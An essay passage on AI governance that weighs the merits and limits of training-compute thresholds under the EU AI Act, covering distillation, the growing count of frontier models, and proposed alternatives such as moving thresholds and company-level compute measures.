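Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the most advanced language models have consistently been the ones with the most training compute. GPT-5 is an exception, since it outperformed GPT-4.5 with less. But a filter only has to separate the leading models from the thousands that are far behind, not rank the leaders correctly.

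Cutting compute to stay below a threshold usually weakens the model, but distillation can avoid this. A company that trains its own teacher model still has to pay for that training, and Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the teacher may come under the AI Act even if it stays in-house. Distilling a competitor's model is much cheaper. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose.

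Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 instead of some other number, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale. One model had already exceeded the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences by a factor of six without clearly being more dangerous than earlier ones, and a developer could avoid that threshold by keeping such sequences below half of the training data.

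Hooker also argues that small models are catching up. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. This is weaker evidence against compute as a measure than it seems, because a model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train, as Qwen3-8B did. Hooker's point about safety is harder to answer, because a compute threshold treats two models with the same training compute as equally risky even if only one has learned to refuse dangerous requests.

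How much this matters depends on what happens when a model exceeds the threshold. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a crude proxy is good enough for light duties, such as registering a model with the government, where a mistake does little harm. Banning a model from certain uses would require much better evidence. The AI Act's duties fall between these extremes, and a developer's right to contest the presumption reduces the harm from a mistake.

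A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. According to Epoch AI, the first known model above 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 (range 61 to 528) by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. The Commission could raise that threshold, but this would exempt models whose capabilities had not changed.

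Hooker proposes a threshold that moves automatically to cover a fixed percentage of each year's models, combined with an index of several measures of risk. This fits the AI Act, which is concerned with models that match the most advanced ones. It fits less well if the worry is a specific ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because a model with that ability would be no less dangerous after stronger models had come out.

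The Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers doubt that updating the number will be enough, because training methods are changing as well as their efficiency. They recommend combining compute with benchmarks and expert testing, and doing more research into how each use of compute affects capability. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a promising alternative, though a regulator would have to set the multiplier before seeing a model's results.

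The paper also suggests regulating particular applications, or whole companies instead of single models. A threshold based on a company's total compute for research and training would count the compute for each teacher model, student model and failed experiment once, without dividing it among models. It would still miss a small company that had distilled a competitor's model.
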